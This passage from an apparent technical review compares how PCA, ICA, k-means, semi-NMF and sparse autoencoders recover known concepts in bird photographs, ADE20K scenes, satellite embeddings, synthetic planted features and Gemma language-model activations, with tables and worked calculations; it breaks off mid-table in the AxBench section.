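DMA scores highest at all three levels of correlation, but mainly because ICA's score drops sharply. DMA's best score, 0.435, is still far below the 0.652 that ICA reaches with independent factors. The paper also describes the correlated pair inconsistently, as floor and background colour in the main text but as object and floor colour in the appendix.

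### Bird attributes

For a test on photographs, the researchers used the full CUB dataset of 200 bird species and a ResNet-50 classifier with 512-dimensional embeddings. Each method returned 30 directions. They treated the positive and negative ends of a direction as separate concepts and averaged the scores over each species. They then matched each concept to whichever of CUB's 312 annotated attributes had the highest rank correlation with it. ConceptSHAP is the completeness-based method from Yeh and colleagues. The table gives the mean correlation for the top K concepts:

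| Method | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.789 | 0.602 | 0.497 | 0.440 |
| ICA | 0.515 | 0.442 | 0.412 | 0.390 |
| ACE | 0.623 | 0.579 | 0.550 | 0.527 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.655 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.545 |
| IMA | 0.657 | 0.601 | 0.564 | 0.535 |
| DMA | 0.701 | 0.626 | 0.585 | 0.559 |

PCA has the best single concept of any method, at 0.789, and is still ahead of ACE at K = 10. Its scores then fall quickly, and its last ten concepts average only 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ACE. Leemann and colleagues attribute the decline to the requirement that PCA's directions be perpendicular. They also write that PCA and ICA were "not much better than the random baseline", which is plausible for ICA and for PCA's later components but hard to reconcile with PCA's best score.

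Choosing the best of 312 attributes raises every score. If a concept's 200 species averages were pure noise and the attributes were unrelated, the best match would still have a correlation of about 0.2 on average. Random directions in a trained embedding should score higher, because they pick up some of what the classifier has learned about birds.

This comparison also finds the best attribute for each discovered concept, whereas most tests of recovery find the best concept for each attribute. A method could therefore get an excellent score by returning thirty versions of "white". The measure may favour ACE, because ACE sometimes returns duplicates, while PCA's components must be perpendicular and can't repeat each other. Leemann and colleagues report that ACE often found backgrounds instead of parts of birds, but a background such as water could still correlate with attributes of the species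 that live there.

### Correlation and sparse codes

The study did not include semi-NMF or dictionary learning. Its theory assumes as many dimensions as concepts, so it doesn't cover superposition, the case that sparse autoencoders are meant to handle.

The artificial example shows how correlation could affect a sparse method. Suppose again that 80% of the objects are red spheres, green cubes or blue cylinders, but now with a = b = 1. The six true concepts still have an L1 penalty of 2 for every object. A rival set of six atoms could represent these three common combinations and three rarer ones, leaving out red cube, green cylinder and blue sphere. The penalty is 1.41 for a combination in the set and 5.66 for one outside it. With the correlation, only 10% of objects fall outside the set, so the average drops from the earlier 2.83 to

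0.9 × 1.41 + 0.1 × 5.66 = 1.84.

The composites are now the better solution with only six atoms, even though the codes are non-negative. This holds whenever the three common combinations make up more than about 72% of the objects. PCA is more sensitive to correlation, because when the variances are equal, even a weak correlation mixes its axes.

Weaker correlations may do little harm to an SAE with enough atoms. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes an experiment with two planted concepts. The second occurred in 20% of samples containing the first and in 10% of the others. An SAE with too few atoms mixed the second concept into the atom for the first when the L1 penalty was low, but learned the first concept correctly when the penalty was 100 times higher. An SAE with an atom for each concept recovered both.

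The tolerance for co-occurrence may be much smaller when there are many concepts. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports a theoretical limit of 1/√n on how strongly n concepts can co-occur if its SAE training algorithm is to recover them all. In experiments with artificial data, the share of recovered concepts fell sharply near this limit. For 10,000 concepts the limit is 0.01, so even weak co-occurrence could prevent full recovery.

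## Objects in photographs and places on Earth: thousands of atoms against a few hundred

Most of the tests so far involved a few concepts and about as many directions. Everyday photographs contain hundreds of kinds of object, and researchers typically train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with thousands of atoms on them. Two recent studies compared SAEs with older methods at that scale. On photographs, a plain SAE recovered more than three times as many object classes as PCA or semi-NMF. On satellite embeddings, PCA matched more map classes than any SAE, despite having far fewer directions.

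### Object classes in ADE20K

Beattie and colleagues used DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. It divides each photograph into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and gives each patch an embedding, which has 1,024 numbers in the largest version tested. They fitted k-means, PCA, semi-NMF and an SAE to patches from ImageNet. Then, for each of the 151 classes in ADE20K, they looked for the single direction that best predicted the class. None of the methods used ADE20K's labels to learn directions.

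| Method | Directions | Mean average precision | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 16,384 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.795 |
| PCA | 256 | 0.093 | 0.079 | 0.612 |
| Semi-NMF | 256 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.696 |
| SAE | 16,384 | 0.224 | 0.264 | 0.748 |

The coverage figures correspond to about 4 classes for k-means, 12 each for PCA and semi-NMF, and 40 for the SAE. Even the SAE missed nearly three quarters of the classes.

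PCA and semi-NMF are almost tied. This fits Gillis and Kumar's proof that requiring non-negative codes excludes very little. Beattie and colleagues also found that the two methods reconstruct the embeddings about equally well at a given sparsity. The sign of a PCA component is arbitrary, which may lower PCA's purity, since purity is measured only on the patches at the positive end. It doesn't explain PCA's low average precision, because the probe that ranks the patches can reverse a component.

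Rarity is a more likely reason for PCA's result, because a concept found in one patch in 151 contributes little variance. In the study's first version, the SAE had one atom for "person" and another for "toilet". PCA had no component for "toilet", and its component for "person" did not respond consistently to the whole body.

### How k-means can be pure and find almost nothing

k-means has the highest purity in the table and the lowest coverage. Purity depends on only 16 patches per cluster, whereas average precision depends on every patch of a class. With 16,384 clusters and 151 classes, an average class would fill about 108 clusters. A cluster that contained nothing but chairs would then hold less than 1% of the chair patches. All patches outside the cluster tie, so the average precision of a perfectly pure cluster is roughly

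AP ≈ r + (1 − r)π,

where r is the share of the class that the cluster holds and π is the frequency of the class. With r = 1/108 and π = 1/151, this gives 0.016. To reach the coverage threshold of 0.3, a pure cluster would have to hold about 30% of its class.

The measured average of 0.031 is slightly better. ImageNet contains many animals that rarely appear in ADE20K's rooms and streets, so the ADE20K classes probably occupy fewer clusters than this calculation assumes. Even so, the best matches were nearly useless. In the first version, the cluster that best predicted "person" consisted of road patches, and k-means had a probe R of 0.001.

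A "red sphere" cluster among the nine coloured shapes has the same problem, since it contains only a third of the red objects. An SAE can avoid this by using several atoms for one patch, so a "chair" atom can be active on both wooden and metal chairs. k-means would probably have covered more classes with a few hundred clusters, because each cluster could have held more of a class.

### Better SAEs with the same number of atoms

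The plain SAE's published lead shrank between the 2025 version of the study and the 2026 revision. Its average precision fell from 0.313 to 0.224 and its coverage from 0.417 to 0.264, while the figures for k-means and PCA stayed the same. The SAE's purity is 0.748 in both versions, which is odd because its reconstruction error also changed. It still scores well above PCA.

In the revised results, Matryoshka SAEs covered about 41% of the classes, compared with 26% for the plain SAE. Combining Matryoshka training with TopK gave an average precision of 0.389, which is 0.165 above the plain SAE. This is a larger difference than the plain SAE's lead of 0.131 over PCA. Matryoshka SAEs probably do better because their smallest nested sets must reconstruct every embedding with few atoms, which discourages them from splitting a general concept into many narrow ones.

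The embedding matters as much as the type of SAE. Beattie and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 16,384 atoms on three sizes of DINOv3 and on several layers of each. These are some of the results:

| DINOv3 model | Parameters | Layer | Mean average precision | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22 million | 7 of 12 | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.744 |
| Small | 22 million | 12 of 12 | 0.203 | 0.245 | 0.742 |
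| Base | 86 million | 12 of 12 | 0.312 | 0.430 | 0.812 |
| Large | 303 million | 14 of 24 | 0.076 | 0.079 | 0.523 |
| Large | 303 million | 22 of 24 | 0.267 | 0.384 | 0.655 |
| Large | 303 million | 24 of 24 | 0.319 | 0.450 | 0.809 |

Coverage is 45% in the last row but 41% in the main results, another sign that the revision did not update every figure. This discrepancy is much smaller than the differences between layers. Later layers were harder to reconstruct at a given sparsity, yet their atoms matched more classes. From layer 7 to layer 12 of the small model, coverage rose more than fourfold while purity barely changed, so an SAE, like k-means, can have high purity but poor coverage.

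### Fish parts and butterfly wings

Rare concepts are also hard to recover with SAEs. Beattie and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on 56,300 pictures of fish and scored it on 4,600 others whose patches were labelled for ten body parts. In the first version, it covered nine of the ten parts, with an average precision of 0.610, and recovered common parts more reliably than rare ones. Ten body parts are probably an easier target than 151 kinds of object, because pictures of fish vary less than photographs of rooms and streets. The published scores for fish include no PCA or k-means baseline.

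A test added in the revision used wing patterns that specialists use to tell subspecies of *Heliconius* butterflies apart. For each of three pairs of look-alike butterflies, the researchers ranked the atoms by how well they separated the pair and inspected the top five. By their own judgement, 12 of the 15 atoms marked a known diagnostic trait. For one pair, all five marked the black bar or stripes on the hindwing, so the 12 atoms represent far fewer than 12 traits. The ranking also used the subspecies labels, which guided the search toward the differences that matter.

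### How much the number of atoms explains

The SAE in the main comparison had 64 times as many atoms as PCA and semi-NMF had components. Chance matches can explain little of the SAE's lead, because the researchers scored the matches on held-out images. On those images, a direction that matched only by chance would have an average precision close to the frequency of the class, which averages below 0.01.

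More atoms could still help by giving the SAE room for more concepts. In principle, 256 directions are enough for 151 classes, but the methods learned from ImageNet, where they also had to represent animals, textures and everything else that varies between patches. A method with 256 atoms may have none left for lamps and sinks, while one with 16,384 can use a few for them.

k-means shows that a large number of directions is not sufficient, since it had 16,384 and covered about a tenth as many classes as the SAE. But it is a poor control for the SAE's size. Each additional cluster takes patches away from existing ones, which reduces the share of a class that any cluster can hold, whereas an additional SAE atom can share patches with the others. The same number of directions can therefore be a handicap for k-means and an advantage for an SAE.

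At layer 14 of the large model, 16,384 Matryoshka atoms covered 7.9% of the classes, the same share that PCA's 256 components covered in the main comparison. This shows that even thousands of sparse atoms recover few object classes when the embedding does not represent those classes well. It doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because PCA might cover fewer classes at layer 14.

Beattie and colleagues also tried PCA with 1, 4, 16, 64 and 1,024 components. The appendix plots scores for different sizes but doesn't list the values. PCA with 1,024 components keeps the first 256 directions and adds others of lower variance, so the best match on the training images should not get worse. If the researchers chose the size by training loss, as they did for the SAEs, their choice of 256 suggests that the extra components helped little.

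The experiments don't include an SAE with 256 or 1,024 atoms. Scoring only the first 256 atoms of a Matryoshka SAE would approximate a small SAE without training a new one, because those atoms have already learned to reconstruct embeddings with little or no help from the rest. It would also show how much coverage depends on the other 16,128 atoms. Without that result, it is reasonable to attribute some of the SAE's lead to its size, but the large differences between SAEs of equal size make it unlikely that size explains all of it.

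### Land cover in satellite embeddings

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* tested similar methods on embeddings of the Earth's surface. AlphaEarth, a model from Google DeepMind, represents each 10-metre square of land by 64 numbers that summarise a year of satellite images. Another model, Tessera, uses 128. The researchers sampled 210,000 areas of 640 by 640 metres from around the world and used about 100,000 of them for testing.

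Their labels came from 14 published maps of land cover, roads, soils, landforms and similar properties. On AlphaEarth, 159 map classes occurred often enough to score. Because several maps have their own version of "water" or "forest", the researchers also merged the classes into 20 concept groups. The maps contain mistakes and sometimes contradict each other, so these labels are noisier than those for ADE20K.

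PCA, ICA and NMF each had as many components as the embedding has dimensions, while the main SAEs had 1,024 atoms and used about 16 per pixel. The NMF baseline was ordinary NMF, run after subtracting each dimension's minimum from the embeddings to remove negative numbers. The study did not test semi-NMF or k-means.

The researchers scored each direction by its AUC for each class, with signs ignored, on equal numbers of pixels from inside and outside the class. This table counts the classes for which at least one direction reached the threshold:

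| Directions | AlphaEarth, AUC ≥ 0.60 | AlphaEarth, AUC ≥ 0.65 | Tessera, AUC ≥ 0.60 | Tessera, AUC ≥ 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw dimensions | 151 | 147 | 133 | 127 |
| PCA | 153 | 143 | 132 | 123 |
| ICA | 149 | 128 | 115 | 94 |
| Shifted NMF | 139 | 114 | 131 | 122 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 111 | 87 | 74 | 45 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 140 | 116 | 111 | 80 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 146 | 126 | 117 | 98 |

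The SAEs had 16 times as many directions as PCA on AlphaEarth and eight times as many on Tessera but still covered fewer classes, so the difference in the number of directions cannot explain PCA's lead here.

### Why the two rankings differ

Much of the disagreement with ADE20K comes from the scores. An AUC of 0.65 can describe two very different directions. Suppose that a sparse atom is active on 30% of a class and on nothing else. It ranks 30% of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest, so its AUC is

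0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65.

A dense direction can reach the same AUC if its scores are only slightly higher inside the class than outside. If the class makes up one sample in 151, as an average ADE20K class does, the sparse atom has an average precision of 0.30. The dense direction has an average precision of about 0.013 if its scores are normally distributed with the same spread inside and outside the class. Both count as a match in the satellite study, but only the sparse atom would pass the threshold used for ADE20K.

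The results for the concept groups fit this explanation. The median PCA component on AlphaEarth reached an AUC of 0.65 for 9 of the 20 groups, and the median raw dimension did so for 12. By contrast, 88% of the Matryoshka SAE's features matched at most one group, but 80% matched none and only 8% matched exactly one.

The researchers also picked the most specific SAE feature and raw dimension for each group, and compared them on the 13 groups where the SAE did best. Each SAE feature matched only its own group, while the raw dimensions matched a median of eight groups. But the raw dimensions separated their own group better, with an average AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.75 for the SAE features. A raw dimension would therefore make a better map of water, for example, although its values also change with many other things.

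SAE features often cover only part of a group because they are regional. Of three features that respond to woody vegetation, one was most active in the wet tropics, one in dry savannas and one in northern conifer forests. Of the 2,000 areas where the tropical feature was most active, 80% have a tropical rainforest climate. These features may not represent real subtypes of vegetation, because when the researchers divided all forest areas among the SAE's features, the division agreed with maps of biomes and natural vegetation no better than random compact regions did.

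The SAE's strongest features also resembled PCA's leading components. For five of the first six components, the closest atom belonged to one of the six features with the most weight in the codes, with absolute cosines of 0.51 to 0.79. A random set of the same size would reach about 0.41. Since an SAE's weights cannot be negative, each feature represents only one end of a component. On AlphaEarth, these components mainly separate regions of the world, so representing a concept found on several continents may take several features.

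### Controls with random atoms

To control for the number of sparse features, the satellite study includes an SAE with 1,024 fixed random atoms and trains only its encoder. On AlphaEarth, 89% of this SAE's features matched at most one concept group, about the same as for the Matryoshka SAE, and 234 matched at least one group, compared with 136 for the Matryoshka SAE. The apparent specificity of the trained features therefore comes mostly from sparsity, not from learning the right atoms.

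Training improved coverage slightly. At the lower threshold, the trained BatchTopK SAE covered 140 classes, compared with 129 for the SAE with random atoms and 120 for a random dictionary with an untrained encoder. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 11-class gap between the first two is uncertain. The difference in reconstruction was much clearer, with the trained SAE leaving 2.7% of the variance unexplained and the one with random atoms leaving 22%.

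The researchers rejected one score because it depends strongly on the number of atoms and because the SAE with random atoms scored higher on it than the trained one. The score adds up the features that match a concept group, giving less weight to those that match several groups. For an untrained random dictionary, it rose from 16.3 with 64 atoms to 133.4 with 1,024, so an SAE could beat PCA on it merely by being larger.

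*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (Betti, Ricke and colleagues, 2026) uses another score, which measures whether a feature is active in places that lie close together. On AlphaEarth, PCA scored 0.009, barely more than the 0.008 of a feature that is equally active everywhere. The trained SAEs scored 0.125 to 0.140, but random atoms scored 0.102. The ADE20K study has no comparable control, so it is unclear how much of its SAE's average precision would remain with random atoms.

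### Where the studies agree

Both studies found that Matryoshka SAEs cover more known classes than SAEs trained with a plain L1 penalty. On AlphaEarth, the Matryoshka SAE also covered more classes than the BatchTopK SAE (146 versus 140), although it reconstructed the embeddings slightly less well. In both studies, the SAE with the lower reconstruction error did not always recover more concepts.

Both studies also show that having more directions doesn't guarantee better recovery. On ADE20K, 16,384 clusters recovered fewer classes than 256 principal components did. On AlphaEarth, 1,024 random atoms recovered fewer than 64 components did. Even for reconstruction, the number of atoms had little effect in the satellite study, where going from 512 to 2,048 changed the explained variance by less than one percentage point.

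Choosing different atoms for each input mattered more. The first 16 principal components explained 70% of AlphaEarth's variance. Keeping the 16 components with the largest weights for each pixel, out of all 64, raised this to 88%, compared with 97% for the BatchTopK SAE. Choosing components for each pixel therefore gave about two thirds of the SAE's improvement over the first 16 components, without a larger dictionary.

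Neither study compared PCA with an SAE of the same size. Betti and colleagues did train SAEs with only as many atoms as the embedding has dimensions, on networks that turn geographic coordinates into embeddings. For locations spread evenly over land, these SAEs explained 96% of the variance for one network and about half for another. They did not include PCA or score the atoms against labelled classes, so the effect of the SAEs' extra atoms on concept recovery remains unmeasured.

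## Artificial embeddings with planted features: where the true vectors are known exactly

Labels show which photographs contain a lamp, but not which vector, if any, a model uses for "lamp". To compare a method's vectors with the true ones, researchers build artificial embeddings by adding up vectors they have chosen. They can then change one condition at a time to see when the method fails to recover those vectors. Most of this work concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the easier tests, an SAE recovers nearly all the planted vectors if it has enough atoms and activates about the right number of them. It does worse when the concepts far outnumber its atoms or when some concepts imply others.

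### More features than dimensions

Researchers usually call a planted vector a feature, and they often plant more features than the embedding has dimensions. They suspect that real networks also represent more features than they have dimensions, an idea called superposition. A space of D dimensions can hold only D mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value.

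Overlapping features remain readable as long as few are active at once. If all features have length one, projecting an embedding z onto feature i gives

z·vᵢ = uᵢ + Σ uⱼ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over the other active features j.

The first term is the weight of feature i, and the sum is interference. If K random features are active with a weight of 1 each, the interference is typically about √(K/D). For five active features in 256 dimensions, this is 0.14, which is small compared with the weight of 1. If 512 features were active at once, it would be 1.4, which is too large to read off a single feature this way.

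With 512 features in 256 dimensions, PCA, ICA and any other method that returns at most one direction per dimension would miss at least half of the features. k-means, semi-NMF and dictionary learning can return more than 256 vectors, though these won't necessarily match the planted features.

### Building a test, and the first results

Researchers usually plant random vectors of length one. Each sample is the sum of a few of these vectors with random positive weights, sometimes with added noise. To make features occur together, experimenters can draw correlated random numbers, one per feature, and activate each feature whose number passes a threshold. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead divided the features into groups and took each sample's features from a single group.

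An influential early test came in 2022 from researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They planted 512 random features in 256 dimensions, with about five active per sample. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and scored them by mean maximum cosine similarity:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, vⱼ),

where fᵢ is a planted feature and vⱼ an atom. This is the best-match rule with signs counted. Surplus atoms don't raise the score much by chance. In 256 dimensions, 512 random atoms would score about 0.19, and eight times as many would score about 0.23.

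With 512 atoms, the SAE recovered the features almost completely for L1 penalties from about 0.03 to 0.3. When the penalty was too low, the SAE reconstructed its inputs well but recovered the features poorly. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many atoms as features also recovered nearly all the features, although larger dictionaries needed larger penalties.

Spare atoms did far more harm with the nine coloured shapes, where three were enough to replace every concept with a combination, because those shapes have only nine combinations, each with fixed weights. Here, there are about 3 × 10¹¹ ways to choose five features out of 512, so an atom for any one combination would rarely be useful.

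The success did not carry over to a small language model, where the results looked quite different. A reader suggested that two features per dimension were too few to produce strong interference, and Sharkey, one of the researchers, agreed that this probably explained much of the mismatch. *Minor sparse coding update*, a 2023 follow-up by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, found a closer resemblance to the planted data, but in an even smaller language model.

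### Too few atoms

An SAE with fewer atoms than features could in principle learn some features exactly and ignore the rest. *Feature Hedging* tested this with two perpendicular features and a single atom:

| How the second feature occurs | What the atom learned | Does a higher L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|
| independently of the first | the first feature | not needed |
| only together with the first | the first plus about a quarter as much of the second | no |
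| more often with the first | the first plus some of the second | yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| less often with the first | the first minus some of the second | no |

A short calculation explains the quarter. Suppose that a share P₁ of samples contains only the first feature, a share P₁₂ contains both, and every weight is 1. Let the atom point at an angle φ from the first feature, towards the second. For a sample with only the first feature, the atom leaves a squared error of sin²φ. A sample with both has a squared length of 2 and a projection of cos φ + sin φ, which leaves 1 − sin 2φ. The average error is therefore

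P₁ sin²φ + P₁₂(1 − sin 2φ),

which is smallest when tan 2φ = 2P₁₂/P₁. In the experiment, P₁ was 0.2 and P₁₂ was 0.05, so the best angle is 13 degrees. The atom then contains 0.24 times as much of the second feature as of the first, close to the measured quarter.

The independent features weren't mixed in this way because an SAE also has a decoder bias. The bias learned the second feature at a length of 0.2, equal to the feature's frequency. It can represent the average of what the atoms leave out, but because it is constant, it can't adjust when that average depends on which atom is active.

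Adding atoms doesn't fully solve the problem for hierarchies, in which one feature occurs only with another. With an atom for each feature, the L1 penalty is lower if the general atom turns off whenever the specific one is active. An atom for US cities might then stay inactive for New York and Detroit, because separate atoms for those cities already include "US city". This is called feature absorption. Adding a "red sphere" atom to the six concepts of the artificial example has the same effect, switching off "red" for red spheres. More atoms make absorption worse but reduce hedging, the mixing of features in a dictionary that is too small.

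SAEs trained on real language models may well be too small. *Feature Hedging* added 64 atoms to SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b and continued training. At every size tested, up to 65,536 atoms, the existing atoms moved along the directions of the new ones more than expected by chance. This suggests that the old atoms had contained parts of features that the new ones took over.

### The wrong number of active atoms

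Even an SAE with an atom for every feature can fail if it allows too few atoms to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the average number of active atoms, has a correct value, although users normally treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

Their smallest test had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active in 40% of samples, so two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. An SAE with L0 = 2 recovered all five exactly. With L0 = 1.8, the atoms for the other four each gained a component of the first, even though training started from the true vectors. When the correlation was −0.4, they gained a negative component instead. When the features were uncorrelated, the atoms did not mix them.

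The researchers then planted 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and about 11 features active per sample. They compared three values of L0:

| L0 | What the SAE learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | every atom mixed several features |
| 11 | all the true features |
| 18 | many correct atoms, others mixed |

They show recovery as heat maps of cosines, without summarizing it in a single score. At L0 = 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting this error against L0, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary.

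Their proof uses two perpendicular features and allows one active atom per sample. If the second atom stays fixed on the second feature, the error formula from the single-atom case still applies. When 40% of samples contain only the first feature and 40% contain both, turning the first atom 32 degrees from the first feature toward the second lowers the error from 0.4 to 0.15. If the second atom can also move, pointing it at the sum of both features reduces the error to zero, but that atom is then a composite.

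The proof predicts mixing if the features ever occur together, even when they are uncorrelated. This seems to contradict the five-feature experiment, but the SAE in the proof has no bias. In the experiment, the bias probably absorbed the average of the omitted features, as it did with the two independent features.

The starting L0 also matters. An SAE that started at L0 = 20 and moved gradually to 11 still found the correct features, but one that started at 2 kept many incorrect atoms, so starting too low is worse than starting too high.

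Users of real models don't know the correct L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking for the value at which the atoms have the lowest average absolute cosine with each other. In the planted data, this was the true L0. On the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of atoms also predicted labelled properties best near that value. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The minimum can be broad, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. It also can't be used to compare SAEs with PCA, because PCA's perpendicular axes always have an average of zero, the best possible value, whether or not they match any concept.

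### Sixteen thousand features at once

A larger test combines superposition, correlation and hierarchy. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per sample. They designed the most common feature to occur in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%. They arranged 10,880 of the features in trees, the way "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature could be active only if its parent was, and two features with the same parent could not be active together.

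They trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 atoms, on 200 million samples. They scored the atoms' directions by pairing atoms with features one to one and averaging the absolute cosines. Because this score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), averages over the smaller of the two sets, an SAE could score 1 while missing three quarters of the features. Random atoms would score at most about 0.15.

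No SAE came close to perfect recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC over most of the range of L0. They also had the best F1, about 0.88, when each atom was used to detect its closest feature. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features reached an F1 of 0.974. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each probe but counted an atom as active whenever its weight was above zero.

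Matching Pursuit SAEs choose atoms one after another, much like the greedy coding step in classical dictionary learning. Surprisingly, they reconstructed the embeddings best but had poor MCC and F1 scores. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. More flexible coding can apparently exploit accidental overlaps between features. An ordinary SAE's simple encoder may therefore help it recover features, even if it produces less accurate codes.

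Stronger correlations slightly lowered F1 but had no clear effect on MCC. When the weights varied more, MCC rose for every SAE and F1 fell. The rise in MCC fits the uniqueness theorem for dictionary learning, which relies on varying weights to determine the atoms. F1 fell because weak activations are harder to tell from interference.

With 4,096 atoms for 16,384 features, some hedging is almost inevitable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem to solve, because they expect SAEs for language models to be too small as well. But the main results don't show how much better the same SAEs would do with an atom for every feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds reference points for the same data, including SAEs with random weights and an oracle with 4,096 true features and their exact weights.

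The SynthSAEBench comparison includes only SAEs, so it has no scores for PCA, ICA, semi-NMF or k-means. PCA and ICA could match at most 768 features, or 19% of the 4,096 most common ones. The MCC would not reflect the unmatched features, because it would average over only 768 pairs.

### Concepts without a single direction

All these tests plant single directions, although concepts such as temperature or hue vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead planted manifolds (curves or surfaces, such as a circle). Each sample was a sum of points from a few manifolds in 128 dimensions, and the SAEs had 512 atoms.

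They count a manifold as captured if a small, fixed group of the SAE's atoms reconstructs every point on it. The group can have at most as many atoms as the manifold's subspace has dimensions, so at most two for a circle. As with single directions, intermediate sparsity worked best, with capture peaking at about four active atoms per sample. With fewer, the manifold was split among unrelated groups of atoms, which the researchers call shattering. With more, many redundant atoms were active for each point, which they call dilution.

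If weights can't be negative, the limit of two atoms is too strict for a circle around the origin, because two atoms can reach only the wedge between them. Covering the circle takes at least three, which is also why semi-NMF can need one extra atom.

The artificial example shows what happens to a continuous concept. Suppose the colours can take any hue on the circle through red, green and blue, all equally common, and the SAE may use one colour atom per object. The best atoms are evenly spaced, but their starting position is arbitrary:

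| Colour atoms | Colour variance left unexplained | Cosine between matching atoms from two runs, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 9% | 0.87 |
| 12 | 2% | 0.97 |

The number of atoms depends on how much error is acceptable, not on how many colours have names. If two colour atoms can be active at once, three atoms are enough to reconstruct every hue exactly, but their positions are still arbitrary.

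Bhalla and colleagues grouped atoms by recording which were active in each sample and fitting a statistical model of how the atoms in each pair affect each other's activity. The groups matched the planted manifolds, even when no small group of atoms had captured a manifold by itself. Searching for groups of atoms may therefore work better for continuous concepts than interpreting atoms one by one.

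Real concepts may not be as smooth as the planted ones. Bhalla and colleagues report that moving a language model's embedding between weekdays changes the model's output smoothly, but Gupta and colleagues measured an uneven change. The experiments may have used different layers or different paths between the days, and either difference could affect the result.

### Agreement between runs

Squires and Ravikumar cite the finding that SAEs with different random starting points can learn very different concepts. One possible explanation is that the atoms' positions on a manifold are arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues argue that such dictionaries may be different but equally valid descriptions of the same manifold. In the hue example, two runs with three colour atoms each could have a worst-case cosine of 0.5 and be equally accurate.

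If a concept has a single direction and two runs disagree about it, at least one run is wrong. For example, if their atoms for the concept are 60 degrees apart, at least one atom is 30 degrees or more from the true vector, so its cosine with that vector is at most 0.87.

Conjecture proposed choosing the size of an SAE by how closely different runs agree, reasoning that there are many wrong dictionaries and only one right one. But with the frequencies in the single-atom test, the error has only one minimum, 13 degrees from the planted feature. Every run should end up there, so the runs would agree almost perfectly on the wrong direction.

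### Data made to suit the method

The main objection to planted tests is that the data satisfy the assumptions of the method being tested. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this and treat success on SynthSAEBench as a minimum requirement. They argue that an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real language model.

That argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because planted data can also be harder than real data. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how many features a language model has or how strongly those features are correlated. They also choose feature directions without regard to which features occur together. A trained network might place co-occurring features further apart to reduce interference, which would make them easier to recover.

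Some results carry over to real embeddings. Matryoshka SAEs recovered more labelled object classes than plain SAEs in Beattie and colleagues' photographs, despite worse reconstruction, and they show the same pattern on SynthSAEBench. This makes it more likely that the benchmark reproduces some of the difficulties SAEs face in practice. It doesn't support the researchers' further claim that the bottleneck is the SAEs rather than the hypothesis that concepts are directions, because the planted tests show that SAEs can fail when the hypothesis is true, but not how often it is true of a real network.

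The objection is stronger when a test compares different kinds of method. Sparse, overlapping features favour SAEs over PCA. Perpendicular features with uncorrelated scores and clearly different variances would favour PCA just as strongly. Samples with only one active feature each would suit k-means.

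## Text concepts in language models: unsupervised directions beside supervised ones

Researchers have long looked for structure in language networks without using labels. In 1991, Elman used PCA to follow the hidden states of a small network from word to word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Supervised methods are now an option for almost any concept, because another language model can write labelled examples on request. In comparisons, supervised directions have detected text concepts far better than PCA, but only slightly better than SAE atoms chosen with the help of labels.

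The comparisons test directions on detection and steering. In detection, a direction's scores must separate texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. In steering, researchers add the direction to a model's embeddings while it generates text and check whether the concept appears in the output. Detection is closer to recovery as the earlier tests measured it. Steering shows whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, but the result also depends on how strongly researchers apply the direction and how strongly they can apply it before the output becomes incoherent.

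### Five hundred concepts from an SAE's own labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities on two sizes of Google's language model Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers of each. Language models had already written a short description of each atom in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models. *AxBench* used a sample of 500 descriptions per layer as its concepts.

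For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained it, and Gemma's ordinary answers served as texts without it. The methods could learn from 144 labelled texts, half with the concept and half without, and were tested on detecting it in about 72 others. The test texts included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense, for example a text about a financial bank when the concept is about rivers.

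The table gives averages over the four layers. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines a language model's ratings of how well the output includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

| Method | Use of labelled texts | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | computes the direction from both classes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
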